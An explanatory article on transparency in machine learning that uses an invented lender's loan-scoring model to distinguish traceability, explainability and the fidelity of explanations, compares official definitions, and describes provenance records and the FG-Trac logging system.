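# Transparency in machine learning: traceability, explainability and the fidelity of explanations

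## How a machine-learning decision is produced, and what people ask to see

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by automatically adjusting them to fit a set of examples, so that programmers don't have to write out every rule. The adjusted program is called a model. Banks use models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Transparency in machine learning is the degree to which people can find out how a model was made, understand what it does, and check that an explanation of it is correct. In *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers define transparency, interpretability and explainability poorly and often use the terms interchangeably.

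Larkfield Credit, an invented lender, makes personal loans of a few thousand dollars and wants a model to estimate which applicants will fail to repay. A sequence of steps, called the pipeline, leads from Larkfield's old loan files to its answer to a new applicant.

### From past loans to one refusal

Larkfield starts by collecting records of loans from earlier years. For each borrower, it records six facts as they stood on the day of the application: monthly income, debt payments as a share of income, months in the current job, missed payments in the past two years, length of credit history, and the number of on-time rent payments in the past twelve months. Each fact, in the form the model receives, is called a feature. The rent figure comes from a firm that buys payment data from landlords, and the other five come from the application form and a credit bureau.

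Lenders use sources like rent records to assess people with a "thin file", a credit history too sparse to judge them by. Models that use such data may still err, so International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) argues that applicants must be able to see why they were rejected and challenge the decision. Rent and employment records can also serve as proxies in unfair lending, according to a Federal Reserve warning reported in PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

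The next step is to give each loan a label, which is the outcome that the model should predict. Larkfield's staff label a loan "default" if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within the first year, and "repaid" otherwise. The 90-day threshold is a choice, and with a 60-day threshold some of the "repaid" loans would have been labelled "default". People whom Larkfield turned away have no label, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

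The raw table has 20,600 rows. Removing 600 duplicates leaves 20,000 loans, of which 3,000 defaulted. These proportions are realistic. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) uses 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. About 1,100 of Larkfield's borrowers have no rent record because their landlords do not report to the data firm. A programmer fills each of these blanks with a zero, so a tenant with no record looks the same in the data as one who never paid on time.

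Larkfield then splits the loans at random into 12,000 for training, 4,000 for choosing settings and 4,000 for a final test. A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new applicants, and this shows only when it is tested on loans that played no part in training.

Larkfield trains a gradient boosting machine, the kind of model that *Model Interpretation*, a chapter in mlr3's handbook for programmers, uses to demonstrate explanation methods. Training starts with the same guess for everyone, the overall default rate. It fits a small decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no splits, such as whether debt payments exceed 35% of income) to the errors of that guess and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the guess. It then fits another tree to the remaining errors, and repeats this until the model is a sum of 500 trees. A final formula converts the sum into a score between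 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant will default.

To turn a score into a decision, Larkfield needs a threshold above which it refuses the loan. Suppose a loan earns $400 in interest if the borrower repays and loses $1,600 on average if the borrower defaults. With a default probability of p, the expected gain is 400(1 − p) − 1,600p, which reaches zero at p = 400/2,000 = 0.20. Larkfield therefore sets its threshold at 0.20. The threshold depends on what the lender earns and loses on a loan, not on the training procedure, so another lender with the same model and thinner margins would refuse more people.

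The model is tested on the 4,000 untouched loans. A common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Alcarva's results suggest how much lenders could gain from complicated models. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the features converted into a probability, reached an AUC of 0.734. A neural network reached 0.792, which means it ranked about six more pairs in every hundred correctly.

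Deployment connects the finished model, which Larkfield labels version 4, to the lender's website. The model then stays unchanged until someone releases version 5. The ECB, which supervises the euro area's large banks, reported in November 2025 that none of the real banks in its sample let a model keep learning after deployment either, to keep models stable and auditable. For credit scoring, banks told the ECB that they rely on well-established machine learning alongside traditional models, and none reported using generative AI. Some lenders outside that group have moved to more elaborate models. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), the US checkout lender Affirm now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and approves some people its older models would have declined.

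An applicant, Joan Pryce, asks Larkfield for a loan. The website assembles her six features, version 4 computes a score of 0.27, and the software compares 0.27 with 0.20. A refusal goes out within seconds, without any employee having looked at the application.

Whether a person looks at each case depends on how an organisation fits the model into its work. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) found this in *Transparency as Answerability* when they mapped ways for a municipality to adopt an AI recruitment tool. If the tool only checked hard requirements, people still assessed every candidate who met them. If a cut-off on the tool's ranking replaced the selection meeting, candidates below the cut-off were eliminated without any human assessor seeing them. The tool was identical in both arrangements, so testing it alone could not have distinguished them.

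### Black boxes, surrogates and feature attributions

To Pryce, version 4 is a black box, meaning a model whose workings she cannot see or could not follow if she did. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) distinguishes the opacity that companies create on purpose, by keeping code and data as trade secrets, from the opacity inherent in complex models. Larkfield's own developers face only the inherent kind, because they can print all 500 trees but nobody can hold their sum in mind. Neural networks are even harder to follow. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* says that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, which no human could follow from input to output. A lender that buys its model may also face secrecy, and FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) notes that smaller institutions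 often find it advantageous to use outside vendors.

A lender can use a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. Otherwise it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a trained model. Most banks in the ECB's sample use some kind of explainability tool to monitor their models.

One such method builds a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the steps for insurers: train the black box, run it on a new dataset, then train a readable model with its predictions as the target. At Larkfield, a developer takes the 4,000 test applications, records whether version 4 would approve or refuse each one, and fits a small decision tree to those answers. The tree refuses anyone who has missed two or more payments, has debt payments above 40% of income, or has been in their job for under six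 months, and it approves everyone else. It agrees with version 4 on 3,600 of the 4,000 applications. The developer fitted the tree to version 4's decisions, not to actual repayments, so a good surrogate will repeat any systematic mistakes version 4 makes.

A feature attribution takes a different form. It gives each feature a number for its contribution to an output. In a linear model the arithmetic is easy, because a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. Version 4 has no single weight per feature, so an attribution method has to estimate the contributions by running the model on many altered inputs. The average score at Larkfield is 0.15 and Pryce's is 0.27, and the method divides the difference of 0.12 among her features:

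| Feature | Pryce's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| On-time rent payments, past 12 months | 0 | +0.08 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 31% | +0.03 |
| Months in current job | 7 | +0.03 |
| Length of credit history | 14 months | +0.02 |
| Monthly income | $3,400 | −0.01 |
| Missed payments, past two years | 0 | −0.03 |

The surrogate tree is itself a model, and anyone can run it on the next application. It is a global explanation, meaning that it describes the original model's behaviour as a whole. The table is a local explanation, which concerns a single output. Its numbers apply only to Pryce's score and give no prediction for anyone else.

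The categories overlap. A widely used method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one application, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple model that holds only near that application. The simple model is a local surrogate, and its weights serve as feature attributions. *Methods Overview* warns that attribution methods such as LIME are a kind of model on top of the model, so they may be a poor basis for justifying high-stakes decisions.

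### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose an auditor reviews Pryce's case and asks which data and which version of the model produced the decision. The auditor can answer that only from records, and traceability is the degree to which those records allow someone to reconstruct the steps. The records cover the whole pipeline. Lucic and colleagues list, among other things, the model's intended use, the origin of the data, the splits for training and evaluation, the team responsible and the evaluation metrics. At Larkfield the auditor finds version 4, a threshold of 0.20, and a rent figure of zero. The auditor can learn that the zero stands for a blank only from the record of the cleaning step. Pryce has paid her rent on time for years, but her landlord does not report the payments to anyone. The origin of the figure also matters legally. PYMNTS explains that a US borrower's rights after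 a refusal depend on how the lender obtained the rental history.

Pryce is more likely to ask whether she can understand the decision. That is a question about explainability, the degree to which a given audience can be helped to understand a model or one of its outputs, and the answer depends on the audience. Lucic and colleagues suggest that an end user may want only a ranking of the most important features, while an engineer may need the individual values for every case. Some applicants want to know what would change the result. PyKale's *Machine learning transparency*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a customer who wonders how a 3% pay rise would affect her eligibility. For Pryce, that rise lifts her income to $3,502 and lowers her debt share to 30.1%, but when Larkfield runs version 4 again the score is 0.26, still a refusal. With twelve on-time rent payments instead of zero,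 the score is 0.17 and she gets the loan. That drop of 0.10 differs from the 0.08 that rent contributes in the table because the table compares Pryce with the average borrower, not with someone who always pays on time.

A developer at Larkfield worries instead about whether the explanation is true of the model. The usual measure is fidelity, meaning the agreement between a surrogate and the black box. Pryce has no missed payments, a debt share of 31% and seven months in her job, so the surrogate tree would approve her, but Version 4 refused her. A letter with reasons based on the tree would be easy to read but wrong, and she would have no way to tell. Brännström and colleagues point out more generally that a post-hoc explanation can satisfy its recipient without being grounded in how the system reached its decision. FinRegLab accordingly lists, as one step a lender can take, checking that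 a particular explanation technique is reliable where the lender uses it.

People in any role may ask any of the three questions. Pryce may want to know where the zero came from, while an auditor will usually want answers to all three, and to other questions that cannot be answered from a single case. Alcarva's logistic regression left out sensitive attributes but still had a disparate-impact ratio (the approval rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of the comparison group) of 0.67, where 1 is parity. The more accurate neural network had a ratio of 0.58.

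### Why guidelines came to ask for transparency

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 guidelines and policy documents and found that transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014 but was the dominant one by 2018. The paper suggests that scandals during those years may have increased demands for transparency. In 2016 journalists reported on COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it was almost twice as likely to label Black people high-risk as white people. In 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. Corrêa and colleagues also suggest another possible cause, which is that interpretability was already an established research area with some working techniques, and it is easier to show concern about a problem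 that somebody knows how to start solving.

The guidelines give mostly practical reasons for transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found the principle in 73 of 84 documents, more than any other, and most often as a way to minimise harm and improve AI. Some documents cited legal benefits or public trust, and a few cited democracy. For finance, Ostmann and Dorobantu, in *AI in Financial Services*, give poor data quality, opaque models, complex chains of technology suppliers and the scale of the effects as reasons. Larsson and Heintz add that people habitually speak of knowing as seeing, which makes "transparency" sound good before anyone has settled what should be visible.

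The popularity of transparency as a principle has not guaranteed disclosure. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports that average scores fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025 on a Stanford index that rates developers of large general-purpose models on 100 transparency indicators. Guidelines also differ on what transparency requires. A Council of Europe review of 116 documents found agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement over practice. Jobin and colleagues found proposals to disclose source code, limitations, investments in AI and much else, all under the heading of transparency. Corrêa and colleagues present two differing definitions. One includes audits and an individual's right to know, while the other mentions neither and calls for explanations tailored to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers.

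## How official documents define transparency, and why its parts are independent

Standards bodies and government panels have published definitions of transparency that differ in what they cover. Most require records, or explanations that people can follow. Only one separately requires that an explanation accurately describe the model.

### Four sets of definitions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft published in December 2018. The guidelines list transparency as one of seven requirements and divide it into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means that developers should document their data, including how they gathered and labelled it, as well as the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone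 can look for the reason if a decision turns out to be wrong. PANELFIT's online guide, *Ethical and legal issues*, reproduces the guidelines' wording on traceability. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what it can and cannot do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines transparency and two related terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Transparency covers "what" happened, explainability covers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why", including what the decision means to the user. The framework is under revision, so the wording may change. In Joan Pryce's case, the "what" is that version 4 turned a rent figure of zero and five other features into a score of 0.27, and that the software compared the score with 0.20. The "how"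 is the sum of 500 trees. The "why" is that her apparent failure to pay rent on time raised the estimate above the level at which Larkfield expects to lose money.

An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), deals only with explanations. It sets out four principles for any system that has to be explainable: the system must supply an explanation, the explanation must be meaningful to its audience, the explanation must be accurate, and the system must stay within the limits of its knowledge.

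*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a glossary from the international standards bodies ISO and the IEC, has separate clauses for explainability and transparency. Holistic AI, a vendor of AI-governance software, quotes the glossary's definition of explainability. ISO and the IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) builds on the glossary by cataloguing the information people may need about a system.

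| Source | Term | Wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | Traceability | Data and processes "documented to the best possible standard" | Whether anyone can follow the model |
| | Explainability | "explained in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned" | Whether the explanation is true of the model |
| | Communication | People "must be informed of the system's capabilities and limitations" | How any single decision came about |
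| NIST | Transparency | "what happened" in the system | Whether the recipient can make sense of the information |
| | Explainability | "how" a decision was made | Whether the account of the mechanism is right |
| | Interpretability | "why" a decision was made | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Phillips and colleagues | Explanation | "accompanying evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes" | Whether it is correct or intelligible |
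| | Meaningful | "understandable to the intended consumer(s)" | Whether it is correct |
| | Explanation accuracy | "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" | Whether the recipient can follow it |
| | Knowledge limits | "only operates under conditions for which it was designed" | How the system reaches the answers it does give |
| ISO/IEC, 2022 | Explainability | Ability to "express important factors influencing the AI system results" so that humans can understand | Where the training data came from |
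| ISO/IEC, 2025 | Transparency | "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system" | Who decides what is relevant |

### What the definitions leave out

Suppose Larkfield sends every refused applicant the rules of its surrogate tree in plain English. The letter is adapted to its reader, as the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks, but in Pryce's case it is false, because the tree would have approved her. The group's guidelines contain no separate requirement that would rule out such a letter. They include accuracy under technical robustness, but there it applies to the system, not the explanation.

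The guidelines require an explanation to be true only if the word "explain" implies truth. That is a fair reading of ordinary English, since a false account explains nothing, but it gives an auditor no stated requirement to test. A firm that checked only whether customers understood its letters could believe in good faith that it had complied.

The communication requirement has no counterpart in traceability, explainability or fidelity, and it would have helped Pryce. A sentence on the website could have warned applicants that a model makes the decision and that it has no data on rent paid to landlords who do not report payments. She might then have sent in her bank statements.

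NIST uses some of the same words with different meanings. It defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This information ranges from design decisions and training data to who made which decision after deployment, so NIST's term comes close to traceability. NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system, and interpretability as the meaning of the output given the system's purpose. Larkfield would need both to help Pryce understand her refusal. A representation of a mechanism can be wrong, and NIST's definitions include no check for that, although the chapter refers readers to the *Four Principles* report.

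Phillips and colleagues separate requirements that the other documents run together. Their explanation principle asks only that a system supply some evidence or reason, and they state that it is independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative or intelligible. A letter with a reason picked at random would pass. The meaningful principle adds that the intended recipient understands the explanation. A system could satisfy both principles with an intelligible falsehood, which is why the report includes explanation accuracy as a third. (Accuracy and meaningfulness also interact, since the detail that makes an account exact can make it hard to follow.)

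The report also distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was correct. Larkfield measures decision accuracy by comparing scores with what borrowers later repaid. Those repayments can't be used to check an explanation, which has to match how the model made its decision, whether or not the decision was correct. If Larkfield refuses a man who would have repaid and gives him the true reason, the decision is wrong but the explanation is accurate, so he can see what to dispute. If it refuses a woman who would have defaulted, and cites her income when the model relied on her debts, the decision is right but the explanation is wrong. Decision accuracy already had standard measures in 2021, while researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

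The knowledge-limits principle concerns cases that a system should decline to judge. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. It should report that it found no bird if a user submits a picture of an apple, and that it cannot name the species if the picture shows a bird but is too blurred. The equivalent case at Larkfield is an applicant with no rent record, whom the software could refer to an employee. It currently cannot do so because it receives the missing record as a zero.

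None of the four principles requires record-keeping. Phillips and colleagues define a system's "process" broadly enough to include documentation and information about the data, so an explanation may be about records. But they ask for reasons for outputs "and/or" processes, so a system that gives reasons only for its outputs satisfies the wording.

Records have a much larger place in the ISO/IEC catalogue, which sorts information into four levels (context, system, model and dataset). Its entries range from labour practices to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. Logging has an entry at the system level, and the dataset level has entries for provenance and data preparation. Larkfield's decision to fill about 1,100 blanks with zeros belongs under data preparation. ISO/IEC expect customers to use such information to judge whether a system suits their situation, and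 auditors to use it to check compliance. However, the definition of transparency depends heavily on the word "relevant". Larkfield may consider its treatment of blanks a technicality even though it is the most relevant fact in the file for Pryce.

The ISO/IEC definition of explainability implicitly excludes explanations that cite a feature with no effect on the result, since such a feature is not one of the "factors influencing" it. The definition also covers importance and human understanding, so an auditor who reports only that a system lacks explainability in this sense has not told the developers whether to rewrite the explanation more clearly or replace it with a correct one.

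More recent work treats records and explanations as separate tasks. In September 2025 ISO/IEC published a separate document on explainability, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, with a clause on how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations. NIST has drafted templates for documenting datasets and models under a standards project it announced in March 2025. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and assessors, instead divides transparency partly by audience, with one heading for users and affected people, another for experts, and a further heading for auditability.

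### Process-based and behaviour-based transparency

Researchers also use a distinction that cuts across the official terms. Lucic and colleagues define process-based transparency as insight into the whole pipeline, from development to use, and behaviour-based transparency as insight into how the model makes its decisions, in general or in a single case. At Larkfield, the record of the cleaning step is process-based, and the table of contributions to Pryce's score is behaviour-based.

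In their scheme, explainability means translating either kind of information into something a particular person can understand. They hold that even a simple model needs this translation. A developer can directly read the six weights of a logistic regression with six features, but an applicant who learns that the weight on credit history is −0.4 still doesn't know whether a fourteen-month credit history is a problem.

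The choice between process and behaviour also depends on who is asking. Lucic and colleagues give the example of an executive deciding whether to deploy a model across an organisation. A model card, a short document on a model's intended use and test results, might serve that executive better than feature attributions for five individual cases. Phillips and colleagues report that guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute similarly separates process-based from outcome-based explanations, and includes who was responsible for which decision among the things to explain.

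Traceability concerns process, and fidelity concerns behaviour. Explainability can apply to either, so a lender might explain its data collection well and its model's behaviour badly. A model card with the wrong training dates misdescribes the process, just as a bad surrogate misdescribes the model's behaviour. Fidelity scores do not cover errors in the model card, so an auditor has to find them by checking the records.

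### Three cases

Two properties are independent if a system can have either one without the other. Three properties are independent in a stricter sense if meeting any two doesn't guarantee the third. In each case below, a lender meets two demands but fails the third.

A model can be fully logged and still be too complex for anyone to follow. Larkfield archives the raw loan files, the cleaning script, the random split, the training settings, all 500 trees and every application. An auditor reruns the whole pipeline and gets 0.27 for Pryce, so the decision is traceable. The printed trees are also an exact account of the model, so their fidelity is trivially perfect. But if an application passes through three questions in each tree, Pryce's score comes from 1,500 answers and the sum of 500 numbers. At a minute per tree, working through it by hand would take a little over eight hours. That would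 confirm the 0.27, but the auditor still could not predict the next applicant's score, so the model is not explainable.

Suppose Larkfield keeps its perfect records and also sends applicants the letter with the surrogate tree's three rules, an explanation that is clear but false of the model. The decisions remain traceable, and almost any applicant could understand the letter and apply its rules correctly. But the rules give a different result from version 4 on 400 of the 4,000 test applications, so fidelity fails for those people. The letter can also harm other applicants. Someone who learns that debt payments above 40% of income lead to refusal might pay down a loan to reach 39%, apply again, and be refused again because of a rent record that the letter never mentioned.

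How far explainability is independent of fidelity depends on how explainability is defined. The applicants understand the letter, but they do not understand version 4, since some of what they now believe about it is untrue. If explainability means bringing people to understand the model, then a badly false explanation fails on explainability as well as on fidelity. Phillips and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether the recipient understands the explanation, and leaving its truth to a separate principle. This supports a narrower claim, that an explanation can be perfectly intelligible without being true. A comprehension test on the letter cannot reveal the falsehood, because applicants would give the same answers if the letter were correct.

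The last case is an accurate surrogate of a model whose training data are unknown. Suppose that Larkfield, like many smaller lenders, buys its model from a vendor. The vendor returns a score for each application and discloses nothing else, which is enough for many post-hoc methods. A developer at Larkfield fits a new tree to the vendor's answers, and it agrees with them on 3,960 of the 4,000 applications, or 99%. Fidelity is high on those applications, and the tree is short enough for customers to read. But the model is not traceable, because nobody at Larkfield can find out whose loans the vendor used to train it, from which years, or whether "default" meant 60 days behind or 90.

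Even a surrogate that agreed with the model 100% of the time could not show how the training data was produced. Two training tables can be identical in every cell but have different histories. In one, a zero for rent means that the tenant never paid on time, while in the other, some of the zeros are blanks that a programmer filled in. A training procedure uses only the cells, so with the same settings and random choices it produces the same model from both tables. Any surrogate will then agree equally well with either model, and querying the model cannot show which table was used.

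### The case for keeping them together

Several of the same documents support the view that these notions belong together. The guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI state that traceability "facilitates auditability as well as explainability". NIST describes transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other, and adds that explainable systems are easier to document and audit, so explainability also supports traceability. According to Lucic and colleagues, information about the pipeline can itself serve as an explanation.

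Pryce's refusal supports this side. Suppose the table of contributions, which is easy to read and in which her rent figure counts for most, accurately describes what the model did. Pryce would still probably conclude that somebody had reported her as a bad tenant, and she might spend weeks arguing with her landlord. Only the record of the cleaning step would correct her. An explanation can apparently be accurate and easy to read and still mislead a reader who cannot trace where an input came from. Another worry is that a firm facing three separate demands may meet only the cheapest, which will often be logging, and advertise itself as transparent.

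These points show that the demands help one another and that a person with a real complaint may need all of them, but not that the demands are the same or that one test could cover them all. Separate tests are most useful when something has gone wrong, because the remedies differ. If nobody can follow a fully logged model, Larkfield needs a simpler model or a better explanation, and more logging would waste money. If its letters are false, it has to compare them with the model. If a vendor supplied the model without documentation, Larkfield needs a contract that obliges the vendor to hand over its records.

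Merging the demands into one score would probably worsen the incentive problem, which is a reasonable worry. A lender that sends out false letters could still average 67%, with full marks for records and clarity and none for truth. NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. If an assessor applied that rule within transparency and took the lowest of the three marks, the lender would score zero.

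The opposing view is stronger when it comes to checking explanations. An explanation can be true when no records exist, but an auditor can't confirm it without knowing which version of the model made the decision and what inputs it received. If Larkfield replaces version 4 with version 5 and deletes the old files, nobody can rerun Pryce's application to find out whether the reasons in her letter were correct. The same problem arises with the vendor's model. If the vendor has changed it without notice since Larkfield measured 99% agreement, that figure applies to a model no longer in use.

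## Traceability: what must be recorded and how the record is checked

Rerunning Joan Pryce's application can reproduce her score, but it can't show why her rent figure was zero or which earlier borrowers' loans gave a zero so much weight. Whether Larkfield can find that out depends on how detailed its records are.

### Four levels of detail

The coarsest records are documents about a whole dataset or model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes two common formats. A datasheet covers a dataset's composition, collection, intended uses and licence, while a model card covers a model's performance, limitations and ethical considerations. Larkfield's datasheet could note that about 1,100 borrowers have no rent record, but it would not identify them.

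Version and run records are more detailed. A run is one execution of the training program, and its record should identify the exact data and code that produced the model. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends capturing dataset versions, code commits (saved states of the source code), random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and library versions. Software should record these details automatically, because spreadsheets and ad hoc notes make it hard to tell which configuration produced a result.

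To trace individual training examples, Larkfield would record what it did with each loan's data, including whether the data went into the training set or one of the other two sets. A former borrower could then find out whether Larkfield had trained a model on her loan.

A decision log records the inputs, model version, threshold, score and time for every application. Pryce needs this log first, but a lender may not have one even if its training records are excellent.

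### Following the refusal backwards

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a general vocabulary for such histories, of anything from a data file to a second-hand car. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

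Because an entity has "fixed aspects", changing one of them produces a new entity. In an example from W3C, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge are two entities, connected by the drive. Larkfield's loan tables before and after cleaning are likewise two entities, connected by the cleaning, so a programmer who overwrites the old file destroys the first entity.

The auditor starts from the refusal and asks, for each entity, which activity generated it and what that activity used:

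1. The refusal came from the decision step, which used the score of 0.27 and the threshold of 0.20.
2. The score came from the scoring step, which used version 4 and Pryce's six features.
3. The rent feature of zero came from the step that assembles her data. That step used an empty reply from the rent-data firm and a rule that turns blanks into zeros.
4. Version 4 came from a training run, which used 12,000 loans, the training code and its settings.
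5. The 12,000 loans came from a random split of the cleaned table of 20,000, which a cleaning script had made from the raw table of 20,600 rows.

The path forks at the scoring step. One branch leads through the rent feature to the empty reply, which shows that the data firm had no information about Pryce. The other leads through version 4 to the cleaning script, where the auditor finds the same rule for blanks. PROV also has relations for responsibility. An association links the cleaning to the programmer who ran it, and a delegation shows that the programmer acted on behalf of Larkfield, which keeps some of the responsibility.

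All of this describes what happened, which may differ from what Larkfield planned. *Gypscie* (2026), a paper on a system for managing datasets and models, distinguishes prospective provenance, which catalogues the intended data flows and functions, from retrospective provenance, which the system generates while the steps run. A diagram of Larkfield's pipeline is prospective, so it would look the same even if someone had loaded the wrong file on the day of training.

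### What experiment trackers record and miss

Many developers keep run records with an experiment tracker such as MLflow, an open-source program. According to *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (2026), each MLflow run can hold parameters, metrics, tags and artifacts. *yProv4ML* (2025), which describes a similar tool, defines three of these. A parameter is a value logged once, such as the size of the model. A metric is a value that changes during training, such as the error after each step. An artifact is a file, such as the finished model.

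For version 4, MLflow could record the number of trees (500), the AUC on the 4,000 loans used to choose settings, and the model file. It records only what someone has set it up to capture. The demonstration program in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* uses separate commands to log a learning rate of 0.1, log the error and save a text file. If a programmer deleted one of those commands, training would run as before, but that item would be missing from the record. MLflow can also log standard values automatically, which reduces this risk.

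Larkfield's cleaning script ran before the training run began, so a tracker that started with training would record the cleaned file's name but nothing about the blanks. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, notes that scientific work also needs a layer on top of trackers like MLflow to relate inputs, transformations and outputs, and suggests PROV-compatible records as a way to provide it. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes how yProv4ML does this. A programmer can mark each logged item as an input to the run, and the tool treats everything else as an output, so a forgotten mark would record an input as something the run produced.

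*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a tighter design, in which a language model proposes changes to training code and a ledger stores each trial. Every entry carries identifiers for the proposal, the code change, the run, the metric and the decision to keep or reject the change, so a reader can trace a published table back to the ledger. Some links lead to code-change files and run logs that the public release leaves out, though readers don't need them to recompute the reported metrics. An earlier version of the paper cited a saved state of the code that did not contain the ledgers, and the new release corrects this.

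### FG-Trac: a history for every training example

Trackers seldom follow single examples through training. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, present a system called FG-Trac that does, and that also makes later changes to its records detectable. It writes five logs:

1. The user mapping log replaces each person's identifier with a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the identifier.
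2. The training role log records whether an example went into the training, validation or test set.
3. The modality attention log, which is optional, applies to models that combine several kinds of data. It records how much weight the model gave to each kind, such as brain scans and personal details.
4. The contribution score log holds estimates of how much one example helped or hindered the model on another.
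5. The training action log holds times, computing costs, model versions and training events, and it ties the other logs to a particular run.

The contribution scores need some explanation. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong it is on an example. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. FG-Trac saves the model at several checkpoints during training and computes

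I(j → i) = Σ over checkpoints c of ∇ℓ(θ_c, s_i) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, s_j)

where s_j is the training example, s_i is the example whose prediction someone is asking about, θ_c is the set of parameters at checkpoint c, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The dot means that FG-Trac multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

For example, a model might have two parameters and two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1), which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. At the second they are (1, −1) and (0.5, 1.5), which gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The total is 2, so the training example helped overall, despite hindering at the second checkpoint. FG-Trac adapts an earlier method, TracInCP, which multiplies each term by the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The formula in FG-Trac omits the learning rate, so a late checkpoint with tiny steps counts as much as an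 early one with large steps.

Larkfield could not compute these scores for version 4, because a sum of decision trees has no parameters with gradients of this kind. The role log and the action log would still work.

To protect the logs, FG-Trac arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree. With four entries, it hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, and hashes the two results together into a single value called the Merkle root. Changing one character in any entry changes the root. FG-Trac periodically publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single participant can rewrite unnoticed, while the entries stay private.

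When someone asks about an example, FG-Trac retrieves the entries under the example's hashed identifier, supplies a proof for each, and recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. The proof for the third entry above consists of h4 and the joint hash of h1 and h2, which is all an auditor needs to rebuild the root from that entry. In a tree with a million entries, each proof needs only about 20 hashes. If the roots differ, FG-Trac withholds the entries and warns of possible tampering.

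Chen and colleagues tested the system on a standard set of small photographs and on two collections of brain scans. Each pair of figures below gives the result without FG-Trac, then with it.

| | CIFAR-10 | ABIDE | ADHD-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60,000 photographs | Scans of 871 people | Scans of 582 people |
| Accuracy | 76.4%, 76.2% | 82.0%, 82.0% | 82.4%, 82.7% |
| Seconds per pass through the training data | 9.31, 9.47 | 0.53, 1.31 | 0.28, 0.83 |
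| Change in training time | Under 2% more | 2.48 times as long | 2.93 times as long |
| Size of logs | 1.2 GB | 1.07 GB | 0.48 GB |

The slowdown on the medical data is large as a ratio but adds less than a second per pass. Storage grows faster than the number of examples, with about 20 kilobytes per photograph and over a megabyte per person in ABIDE.

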